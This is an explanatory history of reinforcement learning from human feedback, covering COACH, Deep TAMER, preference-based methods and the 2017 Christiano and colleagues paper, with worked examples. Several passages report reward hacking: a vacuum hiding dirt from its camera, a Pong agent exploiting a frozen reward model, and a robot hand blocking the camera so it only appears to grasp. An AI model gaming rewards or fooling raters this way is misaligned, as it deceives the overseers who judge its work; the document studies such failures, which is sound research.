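A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behavior. Suppose crossing the flowers is worth 0, the detour 6 and the short route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the flowers (V = 0), but −4 for a dog that always takes the short route (V = 10). MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this also explains why praise fades, since the advantage of taking the short route is 0 once the dog always takes it.

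The experiment only roughly supports this function. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of 0, so people should have given it neutral feedback. Instead, their mean feedback was −18.3, no better than for a dog that had got worse.

The algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy's parameters θ after each signal f from the trainer:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

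This is the usual policy-gradient update with the trainer's signal in place of the return. If the signal equals the advantage, the average update raises the expected return, and the policy improves until no small change would make it better. COACH has no reward model, because each signal adjusts the policy directly. When the trainer gives no signal, f = 0 and the policy doesn't change. The algorithm also keeps a fading total of recent gradients and applies the signal to all of them, so that earlier actions get credit too.

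MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms in a simulated grid, with a program giving each kind of feedback in turn:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | Learned the task | Sometimes failed | Did poorly, unless signals also credited earlier actions |
| A score for each action | Failed because of loops | Did best | Did almost as well |
| The advantage | Still did badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

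Each algorithm did best with the feedback its designers had assumed, so the comparison doesn't show which one suits people. The team then taught five behaviors to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer, one of the researchers, used a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned each behavior in under two minutes. TAMER learned three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the other two, which the trainer built up from simpler parts. One of these was going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder.

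TAMER failed partly because the robot lost behavior it had already learned, a problem the team reproduced on purpose. They used a burst of rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward. The burst had led TAMER to predict a large reward for staying still, so a single reward fell short of the prediction and lowered it. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely. The results come from one expert, who deliberately used training techniques that suit COACH.

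*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) corrected the earlier claim that COACH converges on a good policy. COACH's update leaves out the discount factor, so it acts as if γ were 1 and can settle on the wrong policy when the task calls for a lower value. The paper's variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t and provably converges whether the trainer gives rewards, labels or advantages.

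The proof for advantages relies on V being the average of Q under the agent's own policy, which makes the average advantage 0. Later feedback that the update credits to earlier actions therefore cancels out on average. The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer, and the basic guarantee is only that the algorithm reaches a local optimum or a saddle point. In the proof for labels, correct actions can also earn feedback forever, so the proof doesn't cover tasks that stop at a goal, where positive circuits cause trouble.

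### Deep TAMER

By 2017 neural networks could learn to play video games from screen pixels, while TAMER still relied on short lists of features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a deep network. The team, which included Peter Stone, worked at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, Columbia University and the University of Texas at Austin. They wanted agents to learn quickly where training time is critical, including on tasks that nobody can demonstrate. They did not mention risks from advanced AI.

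Their test was the Atari game Bowling, where the maximum score is 270. Several deep reinforcement learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 after days of training. The state was the last two screens, or 51,200 numbers, which is far too many to learn about from a person in a few minutes. Warnell and colleagues dealt with this in two ways:

1. Before any person was involved, they trained a network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from them. During training with a person, only a small network on top of those 100 numbers had to learn.
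2. The program stored every signal from the trainer and learned from it repeatedly. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, and the program made an extra update from the stored signals every 10 steps.

Deep TAMER also assumed a longer delay between an action and the trainer's feedback. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before responding, so it applied each signal to actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier.

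Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practiced training for 10 minutes and then trained an agent with Deep TAMER for 15. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and an expert player's score after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same game screens, and their agents learned nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which suits the method because it is hard to play well but easy to judge.

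The paper appeared in September 2017, three months after the one by Christiano and colleagues, which it cites as similar work. Warnell and colleagues emphasized that the earlier method needed a simulator running in the background, which a robot in the real world may not have, and about 10 million steps of practice in it. Deep TAMER needed no simulator while the person was training it, and 15 minutes at 20 steps a second is 18,000 steps. It needed less practice because, like the original TAMER, it had no separate policy to train. The trainer therefore had to judge the long-term effects of each action within about four seconds.

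## Learning a goal from comparisons of behavior

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two attempts and picks the better one, and the agent learns from those choices without a numeric reward. Because the person sees each whole attempt before choosing, they can judge how it turned out and don't have to predict the effects of each action.

The two groups that introduced this approach in 2011, one in France and one in Germany, presented it at the same conference. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), which members of both groups helped write, sorts the later algorithms by what they learn: a policy, a prediction of which action is preferable, or a score for behavior.

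### Why researchers wanted to avoid numbers

In 2009 Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy for simulated cancer patients. A strong dose shrinks the tumor but poisons the patient, so the reward had to combine tumor size, the patient's wellness and death. They defined it using four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death. In 2012 Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues called the −60 "rather arbitrary" in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and noted that Zhao's group had found that the thresholds and scores strongly influenced the results.

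Suppose a stronger dose earns 4 extra points for a smaller tumor but raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points. If the penalty for a death is 60 points, the added risk lowers the expected score by 3, so the agent chooses the stronger dose. Raising the penalty to 100 points increases that loss to 5, so the agent chooses the weaker dose. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because every treatment with any risk of death then has a value of minus infinity, and the agent can't rank them.

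Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. A treatment that the patient survives beats one that the patient doesn't. If the patient survives both, one treatment beats the other only if it is at least as good on both final tumor size and worst toxicity during treatment. Otherwise, the rule doesn't rank them. This avoids having to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumor is worth, but leaves the agent without guidance on that trade-off.

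The French group started from swarms of robots. People want a swarm to behave a certain way as a whole, which makes it hard to write a reward for each robot or to demonstrate what each one should do. But as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) pointed out in *APRIL*, a person can still watch the robots and say whether they did better than last time.

By the time of their survey, Wirth and colleagues also listed reward hacking as a motive, citing a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward by covering dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. They said they hoped to make reinforcement learning usable by non-scientists.

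### Comparing actions, states and whole attempts

Experts who annotate chess games mark individual moves from blunder to excellent, and they also mark positions by which side has the advantage. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that even a very good move can leave the player in a bad position, for example when it is the only move that avoids immediate defeat.

An action preference is a preference between two actions in the same state. Giving one is demanding because the person has to foresee where each action leads. Learning from these preferences is then fairly easy, since the algorithm only has to pick the preferred action in each state and generalize to states it hasn't seen.

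A preference between two positions is a state preference. It is a little easier to give, because the person doesn't have to compare actions, but they still have to predict how play would continue. The algorithm also needs a model of which actions lead to which states. In chess the rules provide this model, but a robot usually has to learn it.

Most researchers chose trajectory preferences because the person compares two complete attempts and only has to judge what they saw. The algorithm then has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of steps made one attempt better, which is called the temporal credit assignment problem. This is harder if the attempts began in different states, because the preferred one may simply have had a better start. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons in practice.

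### Learning a policy directly

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes a learner that shows a person pairs of short clips, usually 10 steps long, that begin in the same state. Wilson and colleagues assumed that the person has some target policy in mind and tends to choose the clip that looks more like it. The learner tries to find that policy.

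For a candidate policy θ and a clip τ, let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between the clip and what the candidate would do from the same starting state. The probability that a person with policy θ in mind prefers clip 1 is

P(τ₁ preferred | θ) = Φ( [d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)] / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and σ sets how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose σ = 1 and the learner is comparing two candidate policies, A and B. A's behavior is at distance 1 from clip 1 and 2 from clip 2, so a person who wanted A would choose clip 1 with probability Φ(1), or 84 percent. For B the distances are reversed, so the probability is 16 percent. If the person chooses clip 1, the odds of A over B increase about fivefold. The learner applies this update after every answer and samples policies from the resulting distribution.

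The method depends heavily on the measure of distance. Wilson and colleagues added up the numerical differences between the states and actions in the two clips, which works when a few numbers describe the whole situation. A good measure is hard to define for more complicated tasks, because a numerically small difference may be the one the person cares about.

Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues needed no such measure. Their algorithm, from 2013 and 2014, keeps a set of candidate policies, runs them against one another and estimates from the comparisons how often each one wins. It drops a candidate once it is statistically unlikely to be among the best, and makes new candidates by varying the survivors. This is close to the dueling bandit problem, in which a system learns which option is best from head-to-head contests. The method needs many comparisons, because those made between old policies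 can't be used to judge a new one.

### Learning which action is better

Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a program to predict, for any state, which of two actions is preferable. Their version of the cancer task had four possible monthly doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, where 1.0 is the maximum acceptable dose. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a simulated patient with some tumor size and level of toxicity.
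2. For each pair of doses, simulate ten pairs of treatments. In each pair, one treatment starts with one dose and one with the other, and both then follow the current policy.
3. Compare the treatments by the rule about survival, toxicity and tumor size. If one dose wins significantly more often, record a preference for it in that state.
4. Train a separate classifier for each pair of doses to predict the winner from the patient's state. Four doses make six pairs, so there are six classifiers.
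5. To choose a dose for a new patient, let each classifier vote for one of its two doses and take the one with the most votes.
6. Repeat with the new policy, up to ten times.

This procedure learns more from each simulation than one that looks only for the best action. The older algorithm that Fürnkranz and colleagues adapted could learn from a state only if one action was clearly better than all the others. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with nine possible actions, one action was clearly best in 27 percent of the sampled states, while at least one pair of actions differed clearly in 78 percent.

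The team trained the dosing policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. No random mixture of fixed doses could have done as well on both tumor size and toxicity, and fewer patients died than under any of the fixed doses. However, the preferences couldn't show that the learned policy was the best one. A constant low dose led to the least toxicity and the largest tumors, while a constant extreme dose led to the most toxicity and the smallest tumors. The rule couldn't rank these two policies and the learned one against each other, so ranking them required a separate measure, the death rate.

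A program, not a doctor, compared the treatments in this experiment. Six pairs of doses with ten simulations of each make 60 comparisons for a single patient's state. A program can do this easily, but it is far too many comparisons for a person to repeat over a thousand patients.

### Learning a score for behavior

The remaining approach is to learn a function that gives each trajectory a score, which researchers in this field call its utility. It has a practical advantage over the others, because the agent can score new attempts without asking anyone. The usual form was linear:

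U(τ) = θᵀψ(τ)

Like TAMER's predicted approval, this is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ, but the features ψ(τ) describe a whole trajectory τ instead of a single action.

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested a method of this kind on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. The robot demonstrates a policy, the person says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the robot adjusts the weights and searches for a policy with a higher score. In APRIL, their next version, a program grouped similar readings from the robot's sensors and motors into clusters, and the features in ψ were the fractions of time the robot spent in each cluster.

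To fit the weights, the group used a ranking support vector machine (SVM), a method that Thorsten Joachims had applied to search engines in 2002. For a comparison in which the person preferred τ₁ to τ₂, the loss is

L = max(0, 1 − θᵀ[ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)])

The loss is zero if the preferred trajectory scores at least 1 higher than the other, and otherwise it grows as the gap shrinks or reverses. The algorithm minimizes a constant C times the sum of these losses, plus half the squared length of θ, a term that keeps the weights small.

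Suppose a robot has to find a charging station, and its features are the fractions of time it spends against a wall, in open space and near the station. A person prefers an attempt with features (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) to one with features (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). With weights of (0, 1, 1), the preferred attempt scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the other scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The preferred attempt scores higher, but the gap of 0.4 is too small, so the loss is 0.6.

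The features of the two attempts differ by (−0.4, −0.1, 0.5). Dividing this difference by its squared length, 0.42, gives the smallest weights that produce a gap of 1, about (−0.95, −0.24, 1.19). From one comparison, the robot has learned to avoid walls and stay near the station. It has also learned a small penalty on open space, which the person may not want. If so, further comparisons would have to correct it.

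The Bradley-Terry loss described earlier works similarly but never reaches zero. At a score gap of 1 it is still 0.31, so training continues to widen the gap, whereas the ranking SVM's loss is already zero.

Akrour and colleagues scored the robot's behavior rather than the weights of the neural network that controlled it, because a small change in the weights can change the behavior completely. A slightly stronger tendency to turn left at an obstacle, for example, might send the robot to a different part of the building. The algorithm therefore varied the weights at random, ran the resulting networks and scored what the robot did.

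A score for a whole trajectory doesn't show which steps were good. But if the trajectory's features are the sum of features φ for each step, the score splits up:

U(τ) = Σ θᵀφ(s_t, a_t)

Each step now has a score, which can serve as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. This also roughly handles credit assignment, since steps score high if their features are common in the trajectories people preferred. This method works only if the person's judgment is a sum over steps and the state includes everything the person takes into account.

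In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) learned a reward from comparisons of trajectories and trained a policy on it, which are the two main parts of RLHF. Unlike earlier methods for tasks with continuous states and actions, theirs didn't need a model of how actions change the world. The policy could also learn from trajectories that nobody had judged.

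### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Because people's time was scarce, several groups worked on asking them better questions. Choosing the highest-scoring policy so far as the next one to show would not encourage the robot to try anything new, because a learned weight is zero for any situation the robot has never been in. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for being different from earlier demonstrations.

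APRIL used a more principled criterion, the expected utility of selection:

EUS(τ) = E_θ[ max( U_θ(τ), U_θ(τ_best) ) ]

The average is over all weights θ consistent with the person's answers so far, and τ_best is the best trajectory the person has seen. The criterion measures how good the better of the two trajectories will be once the person has chosen.

Suppose two sets of weights fit the answers equally well, and the best trajectory so far scores 5 under both. A cautious variation on it scores 6 under both. A bold alternative scores 9 under one and 1 under the other, so its average is 5, lower than the cautious variation's. But if the person dislikes the bold alternative, they will keep the old trajectory, which scores 5. The bold alternative's expected utility of selection is therefore (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, against 6 for the cautious variation, so APRIL would show the bold one.

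Because averaging over every possible set of weights takes too much computation, APRIL fits the ranking SVM twice for each candidate, once as if the person had preferred the candidate and once as if they had rejected it. Each fitted set of weights stands for one of the two possible answers, and APRIL gives more importance to the answer that fits more easily with the earlier ones.

Wilson and colleagues tried two other strategies for choosing which clips to compare. One draws two policies from the learner's current beliefs and shows a pair of clips if the policies behave very differently. The other generates many possible pairs and picks the one whose answer is expected to change the learner's beliefs the most. On Mountain Car, the learner needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 chosen by the second strategy. The two clips in a random pair often looked nearly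 identical, so the answers contained little information.

Choosing the questions well made much less difference on two of Wilson and colleagues' other tasks. In one, swinging a two-part robot arm up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough. In the other, balancing a bicycle, they had restricted the clips to start with the bicycle close to upright. From most other positions the bicycle falls whatever the rider does, so the clips would have been hard to tell apart.

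### Who gave the judgments

In most of these experiments a computer program took the person's place.

| Experiment | Who judged | Number of judgments | Size of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues: four control tasks | A program that knew a good policy | From about 25 to several hundred | Policies with 12 to 100 parameters |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues: cancer treatment | A program applying a fixed rule | 60 per patient state in each round | 2 measurements, 4 doses |
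| Akrour and colleagues: Mountain Car and cancer treatment | A program applying a fixed rule | About 15 | Networks with 37 and 397 weights |
| Akrour and colleagues: small wheeled robot | The researchers | 5 | 16 states, 5 actions |
| Kupcsik and colleagues: handing over a bottle | People working with the robot | Unclear | A policy with few parameters |
| Jain and colleagues: moving household objects | A human expert | 20 rounds of feedback | 35 tasks in simulation |
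| Wirth and Fürnkranz: chess | Annotators of published games | 2.12 million | 15 features |

Simulated judges let researchers repeat an experiment a hundred times and measure the result against a known goal. But Wilson's simulated expert chose between clips by the same formula that the learner assumed, so the experiments couldn't show whether people choose that way. In APRIL's cancer task, the simulated judge chose whichever treatment ended with the lowest sum of tumor size and toxicity. That rule set a fixed trade-off between the two, which learning from preferences was supposed to make unnecessary.

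APRIL showed that an agent may need little information to learn a task. Akrour and colleagues compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from a complete expert demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in two rounds on the cancer task and about seven on Mountain Car. APRIL caught up after about 15 rounds on both, though each answer it received indicated only whether its latest attempt was the best so far.

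In 2013 the same group used a real robot and judgments from real people. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag taught a small wheeled robot with a camera to drive up to another robot. After each attempt, one of the researchers touched the robot's front sensors if the attempt was better than the previous best, or its back sensors if it was worse. With 16 states and 5 actions there are about 150 billion possible policies, yet in all five runs the robot found one that reached the target within five judgments. The researchers had made the task much easier by defining the states by hand and giving the robot a table of how its actions change them.

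During one run, the researcher mistakenly chose an attempt that had spent much less time at the target. The robot began to favor having nothing in view, then recovered after the next judgment. It could recover because the algorithm assumed that people sometimes choose wrongly, especially when two attempts are close in quality.

A simulated version of the experiment, on a grid of 25 squares, showed that this assumption can affect how many mistakes the judge makes. When the learner underestimated the judge's reliability, it learned more slowly and kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart. The judge then made more errors, although it was no less competent. *Programming by Feedback*, a 2014 paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, continued the group's work and proposed it as a general way to program computers, in which the user only compares pairs of solutions.

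### Robots that hand over bottles and move knives

Andras Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) taught a robot arm with a three-fingered hand to pass a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. The person receiving the bottle can feel whether a handover is comfortable, but what makes it comfortable is difficult to write down. People therefore compared handovers, and could also rate them from 1 to 10. The algorithm learned to predict these judgments directly from the policy's parameters, such as how stiff the arm should be. It could then evaluate a new policy without moving the arm, which is useful because every trial requires a robot and a person.

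The handovers improved steadily and leveled off after about 80 updates to the policy. Wirth and colleagues could not tell how many comparisons this had taken or how close the result was to the best possible. They also doubted that the method would work for policies with many parameters, since it would need far more trials and comparisons.

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) asked for a different kind of help. Their robot planned a path for moving an object, and the user either picked a better path from a short list or supplied a slightly improved one. The improved path didn't have to be good. It only had to be better than the robot's, which is less than a demonstration requires. After each correction the algorithm shifted its weights towards the features of the better path:

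θ ← θ + α [ψ(τ_better) − ψ(τ_robot)]

In the charging example, with α = 1, one such step would change the weights from (0, 1, 1) to (−0.4, 0.9, 1.5) and widen the gap between the two attempts from 0.4 to 0.82.

The tasks included carrying a glass of water past a laptop and moving a knife near a person. In such tasks the shortest path may be unacceptable, and which paths are acceptable depends on the object and the user. Jain and colleagues had an expert score 2,100 paths from 1 to 5, then tested how well the method's learned scores reproduced the expert's ranking. After 20 rounds of feedback, the method scored between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the type of task, on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking. This was among the broadest tests in the field, but the robot could already plan paths and only had to learn which ones people liked.

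The chess experiments used far more human judgments than any of the others, all taken from existing annotations in a database of games. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz turned these annotations into preferences between positions and used them to fit a score for positions. The resulting player approached the strength of one with a nearly optimal hand-written score. Fitting only 15 features took 2.12 million preferences, partly because the annotations were noisy.

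### What kept the tasks small

Typical methods needed only 5 to 40 preferences on the standard test problems, but those problems had very few features. A person's answers to 15 questions can be enough to set the weights on a short list of features, if someone has already chosen the right ones. If the list omits something the person cares about, the method can't learn it from any number of comparisons. For example, the charging robot's features record where it spends its time but not how smoothly it moves or in what order it visits places, so two attempts that differ only in smoothness or order get the same score. Letting the robot build its own clusters removed some of the work of choosing features but didn't solve this problem.

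Some methods could learn scores that weren't linear in the features. Wirth and colleagues and Kupcsik's group used kernels, which score a new example by its similarity to earlier ones. Kernels made the list of features less critical, but they required too much computation for large problems.

The policies were small as well. Methods that search directly over a policy's parameters usually work with fewer than a hundred of them and need many trial runs. Most researchers therefore assumed they had a simulator, and some assumed it could start from any state. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so researchers first had to reduce it to a short description, as Akrour's group did when they turned their robot's camera image into 16 states.

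Long attempts made each judgment less informative. A Mountain Car attempt in APRIL could last 1,000 steps, and the person's answer gave only one bit of information about all of them. Akrour and colleagues suspected that people often like or dislike an attempt because of a few fragments, and hoped to identify those fragments in later work. Wilson and colleagues' short clips avoid much of this problem and are easier to judge. But somebody has to decide which moments to show, and a clip that ends too soon may hide the consequences of a bad decision.

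It was also hard to tell which method was best. Wirth and colleagues found that researchers changed the standard tasks in different ways, by adding noise or altering when an attempt ends, so results on the same task usually weren't comparable. No one had thoroughly compared the strategies for choosing questions either.

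## How far the 2017 paper went beyond earlier work

In June 2017 Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to train agents on tasks far too large for the earlier methods. They wrote that their algorithm followed the approach of Akrour's group and asked people questions much as Wilson's group had. They described their main contribution as making this work with deep reinforcement learning.

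### What was old and what was new

| Part of the method | Earlier work | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Whole attempts (Akrour), or short clips that start from the same state (Wilson) | Clips of one to two seconds that usually start from different states |
| Reward model | Usually a weighted sum of features | Deep networks, which in the Atari games work from the screen |
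| Policy | Up to a few hundred weights | Deep networks trained by policy gradients |
| Choice of questions | Expected value of the answer, or disagreement between likely policies | Disagreement between three reward models |
| Timing | The agent waits for each answer | The agent, the raters and the reward model work in parallel |
| Who judges | Mostly programs or the researchers | Mostly contractors who didn't know the algorithm |

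The 2017 paper's short clips were new compared with Akrour's work, but Wilson and colleagues had already argued that "trajectory snippets" are easier to assess than whole solutions. Akrour and colleagues had already asked questions throughout training, and Wirth's group had trained a policy on a learned reward in 2016.

The biggest change was the size of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues described Akrour's continuous tasks as having four degrees of freedom, while some of their own simulated robots had dozens. In the Atari games, the reward model took in four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, with no hand-picked features. Christiano's group collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but used less than ten times as much human time because short clips are quick to judge.

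### How the system worked

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and sent them to a person, who could choose either clip, call a tie or click "can't tell".
3. The reward model trained on the answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and the agent switched to the updated predictions.

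A tie counted as half a win for each clip. If the model gives one clip a 73 percent chance of winning, its loss on a tie is 0.81, compared with 0.69 if it had predicted 50 percent, so training on ties moves the two clips' scores closer together. The program discarded the "can't tell" answers.

Because the processes ran in parallel, the agent could practice far more than anyone could watch, whereas a COACH agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. An agent played each game for 50 million steps, and raters saw about half a percent of them, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps.

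The reward model consisted of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the agent's reward was the average of their predictions. The program also used these networks to choose which pairs of clips to ask people about. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. A pair was a good candidate if the networks gave the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning, but not if all three gave it 50 percent, since the clips might simply be equally good. Christian Daniel and colleagues had chosen questions in a similar way in *Active Reward Learning* (2014), where they taught a robot to grasp objects.

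Christiano and colleagues also had to stop the agent from learning the goal in other ways. In the standard robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about falling, so they removed these early endings. They also blacked out the on-screen scores in Atari games.

Removing the endings also helped with a problem that Knox and Stone had found. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show where zero is on the reward scale, because adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison. In a task that stops at a goal, this constant can determine whether an agent gets more reward by finishing or by continuing to circle. If every run lasts equally long, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so their ranking stays the same.

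### Clips that start in different places

Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. Yet Christiano and colleagues noted in their conference paper that their clips "almost never start from the same state". The two statements are compatible, given what the person is judging.

Suppose an agent has to keep a pole upright. In clip A the pole starts upright and stays there, while in clip B it starts hanging down and the agent skillfully swings it halfway up. A person's preference for clip A doesn't show that its policy is better, because the agent in clip B had a much harder start. Wirth and colleagues described this difficulty, which is serious for a method that uses such preferences to rank policies.

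Christiano and colleagues used a rater's choice between two clips to score what happened in each clip. If an upright pole is worth 1 per step and a hanging pole 0, the clip where the pole is upright for longer should win, and that choice correctly trains the reward model to give upright poles a higher reward. The agent then has to learn, through reinforcement learning, that swinging the pole up is worthwhile because it leads to those rewards.

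The contractors' instructions, which fit this interpretation, were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. A rater who chose clip B to reward the agent's skill would teach the model that a hanging pole is good. The method therefore still depends on people judging what happens rather than the agent's effort, and on a goal that can be split into rewards for single steps.

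### What the agents learned

The first tests were eight simulated robot tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot walk. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as ones that learned from the true reward. Contractors made the comparisons for six of the tasks, and one of the researchers made them for the other two. To measure the effect of human error, the team also had a program make comparisons according to the true reward. Depending on the task, the human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful.

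With 1,400 answers from the program, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually comes before success, which makes learning easier. In their conference paper, they added that small differences in reward scale or exploration settings might also have been the cause. On the four-legged robot, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot standing upright.

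These robot tasks didn't really need a deep reward model. Their true rewards were simple polynomials of the robot's measurements, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, so a simpler model could have learned them. The seven Atari games were a harder test, and the results were more mixed:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning.
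- In Seaquest and Qbert, the program's answers eventually brought the agent close to that level, but more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent improved a good deal but never caught up.
- In Enduro, a racing game, 5,500 human comparisons beat the standard algorithm that learned from the score. That algorithm rarely passed another car by chance, so it had little to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards passing one.

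In most games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. They often matched agents trained on 40 percent fewer answers from the program. The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Since the program's answers worked there, the problem was probably in the human judgments, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert were confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. Each result with human answers also came from a single run, so small differences between games are unreliable.

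The team then taught three behaviors for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and the Enduro car learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflipping robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

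These three behaviors are the best evidence that the method can teach a goal nobody has written down. But the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and their evidence of success was mostly videos. The contractors worked only on tasks with a known score, and their instructions explained what counted as good play.

Training an Atari agent from human comparisons cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for computing and about $36 for the labor of making 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage. Because labor and computing cost about the same, reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little money.

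### Which parts mattered

The team removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which were responsible for the results. A program answered all the questions in these tests.

The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was then trained only on clips of an unskilled agent and had to extrapolate to anything a better agent might do. In Pong, it sometimes penalized losing a point but did not reward scoring one, and the agent played extremely long rallies, repeating the same movements. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking, and explained that the model can overestimate the reward in situations it has had no feedback on.

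Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Otherwise, the agent may start to behave in ways that raters have never judged. InstructGPT addresses the same problem differently, by penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model, which keeps it near the kind of output that raters have already judged.

Fresh feedback doesn't help if the raters are fooled, though. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

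Choosing questions by disagreement helped less in the 2017 paper than Wilson's results on Mountain Car might suggest, and choosing them at random did better on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule "a crude approximation" and said it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's group had tried to do.

On the robot tasks, comparing single moments instead of clips would have required many more answers to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what they were looking at, so the team looked for the shortest clips that avoided this problem.

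The team also tried training the reward model on the true total reward for each clip instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, where the size of the rewards varied widely. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards roughly to their sign, neither was consistently better. The team's main reason for using comparisons was that people find them easier to give consistently, but this test couldn't measure that.

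### Stated motives, and similar work at Berkeley

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the research. They wanted an alternative to hand-written rewards so that people could use reinforcement learning more widely, and they were worried about AI systems with the wrong goals. For the second, they cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's article "Should we fear supersmart robots?" and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had helped write.

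The announcements emphasised safety. OpenAI called the method a step towards safe AI and the work of its safety team, while Leike and colleagues presented it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety.

A month later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a method that also learned a reward from comparisons. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn how people would like a car to drive, which may differ from how they drive themselves. They showed a person two ways of driving through the same traffic and asked which was better. Their method used the Bradley-Terry formula, with a score that was a weighted sum of five features covering the edges of the road, the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car.

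The Berkeley group went further than Christiano's in choosing questions. Their program designed new traffic situations and pairs of trajectories instead of picking from existing clips. It looked for the pair that would rule out the most possible weights even if the person gave the less informative answer. If trajectory A scores higher under 90 percent of the remaining weights, the answer "A" rules out only about 10 percent of them. If the split is even, either answer rules out about half. In simulation, this method found the true weights faster than random questions or a search through a fixed set of questions.

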